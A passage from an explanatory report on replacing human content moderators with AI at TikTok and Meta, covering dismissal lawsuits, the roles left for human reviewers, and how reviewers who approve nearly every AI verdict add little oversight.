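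The moderators lost their jobs shortly before a planned vote on forming a union, and some are suing TikTok for unfair dismissal and breaches of trade union law, according to TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026). They had asked for their jobs back and for lost pay, and TikTok called the claims "baseless", The Independent reported. Four former moderators brought a second claim, which also alleges harassment and bullying, according to Cloete's *TikTok facing second union busting lawsuit in the UK* (2026).

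A contractor in Spain laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after its work for Meta ended. A small union is suing the contractor and Meta, alleging that the layoffs were retaliation against workers who exercised their rights, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A court could find for the workers without deciding whether AI moderates better than they did.

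Counting layoffs also exaggerates the loss of human review, because companies are moving some of the work elsewhere. TikTok's plan included outside contractors, and *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that platforms cutting jobs in Ireland and Spain are relocating part of the work. To settle the dispute, an independent test would have to give people and AI the same random sample of cases, with enough hard cases and enough languages. Experts would then have to judge the answers without knowing who gave them. Neither company has published such a test.

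### What people are still wanted for

Even companies that automate most of their review want people for some of it, usually cases where intent is ambiguous. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* recommends automating easy cases and keeping people for those that involve unclear intent, cultural context or contested values. But *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that dilemmas that are hard for AI tend to be hard for people too. Passing a novelist's question about poison to a person doesn't make the intent behind it clear. Human reviewers add most when they can do something the AI can't, such as asking the user for an explanation or checking with an employer.

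New kinds of misuse are another reason to keep human reviewers. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes separating an AI's uncertain cases by cause. Cases that are ambiguous under the existing rules go to senior reviewers, while cases that the rules don't cover prompt a change to the rules or to the model. Someone then has to decide what the new rule should be. Meta argues that AI is better suited than people to areas where adversaries keep changing their tactics, such as scams and drug sales. That is plausible when the aim stays the same and only the wording changes, but less so when nobody has described the harm yet.

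Meta still has people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. Appeals are a sensible place for human effort because a mistake can leave someone permanently without their account and because there are far fewer appeals than flags.

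People also produce the labels that train classifiers. Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If the share of tasks that people handle falls from 50% to 10% and volume stays the same, they will produce a fifth as many verdicts. Those verdicts will mostly concern unusual cases, so the company will also need people to label some ordinary ones, or it won't notice when the AI starts getting those wrong. Meta had a small warning in late 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

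Finally, people can be held accountable for their decisions. In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that platforms' new automated moderation had to be temporary. The group now accepts that it is permanent. Writing for the group in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) argue that accountability has to keep pace with automated moderation.

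### Reviewers who approve nearly everything

A company could keep a person in each of these roles and still get very little from them. Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 bans, of which 90 are wrong, about the same share as among Meta's removals. A reviewer who overrules 1% of the recommendations reverses ten bans. Even if all ten reversals are right, 80 innocent users lose their accounts. In general, if the machine is wrong in a share *w* of cases and the reviewer overrules a share *r*, the reviewer corrects at most

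*r* / *w*

of its mistakes, which here is 11%.

A high approval rate can mean that the reviewer is careless or that the AI is usually right. If the AI were wrong in only 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. To tell the difference, a company can seed the review queue with recommendations that it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewer overrules.

If a reviewer approves most of the machine's verdicts, they supply almost none of what the company wants from a person. They adopt the machine's guess about intent instead of resolving the doubt. They are unlikely to discover new kinds of misuse, since they see only what the machine has already recognised. A user who appeals to such a reviewer gets the same verdict again. The reviewer's approvals do harm as training labels, because the classifier learns from its own output while the company believes that a person has checked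 it.

Accountability also suffers, because the reviewer whose name is on every decision is easy to blame when one goes wrong. A reviewer with eight and a half seconds for each case, as in the earlier example, can't really make the decision. The people who chose the model, its thresholds and the reviewer's quota made most of it in advance, and they should have to explain it.
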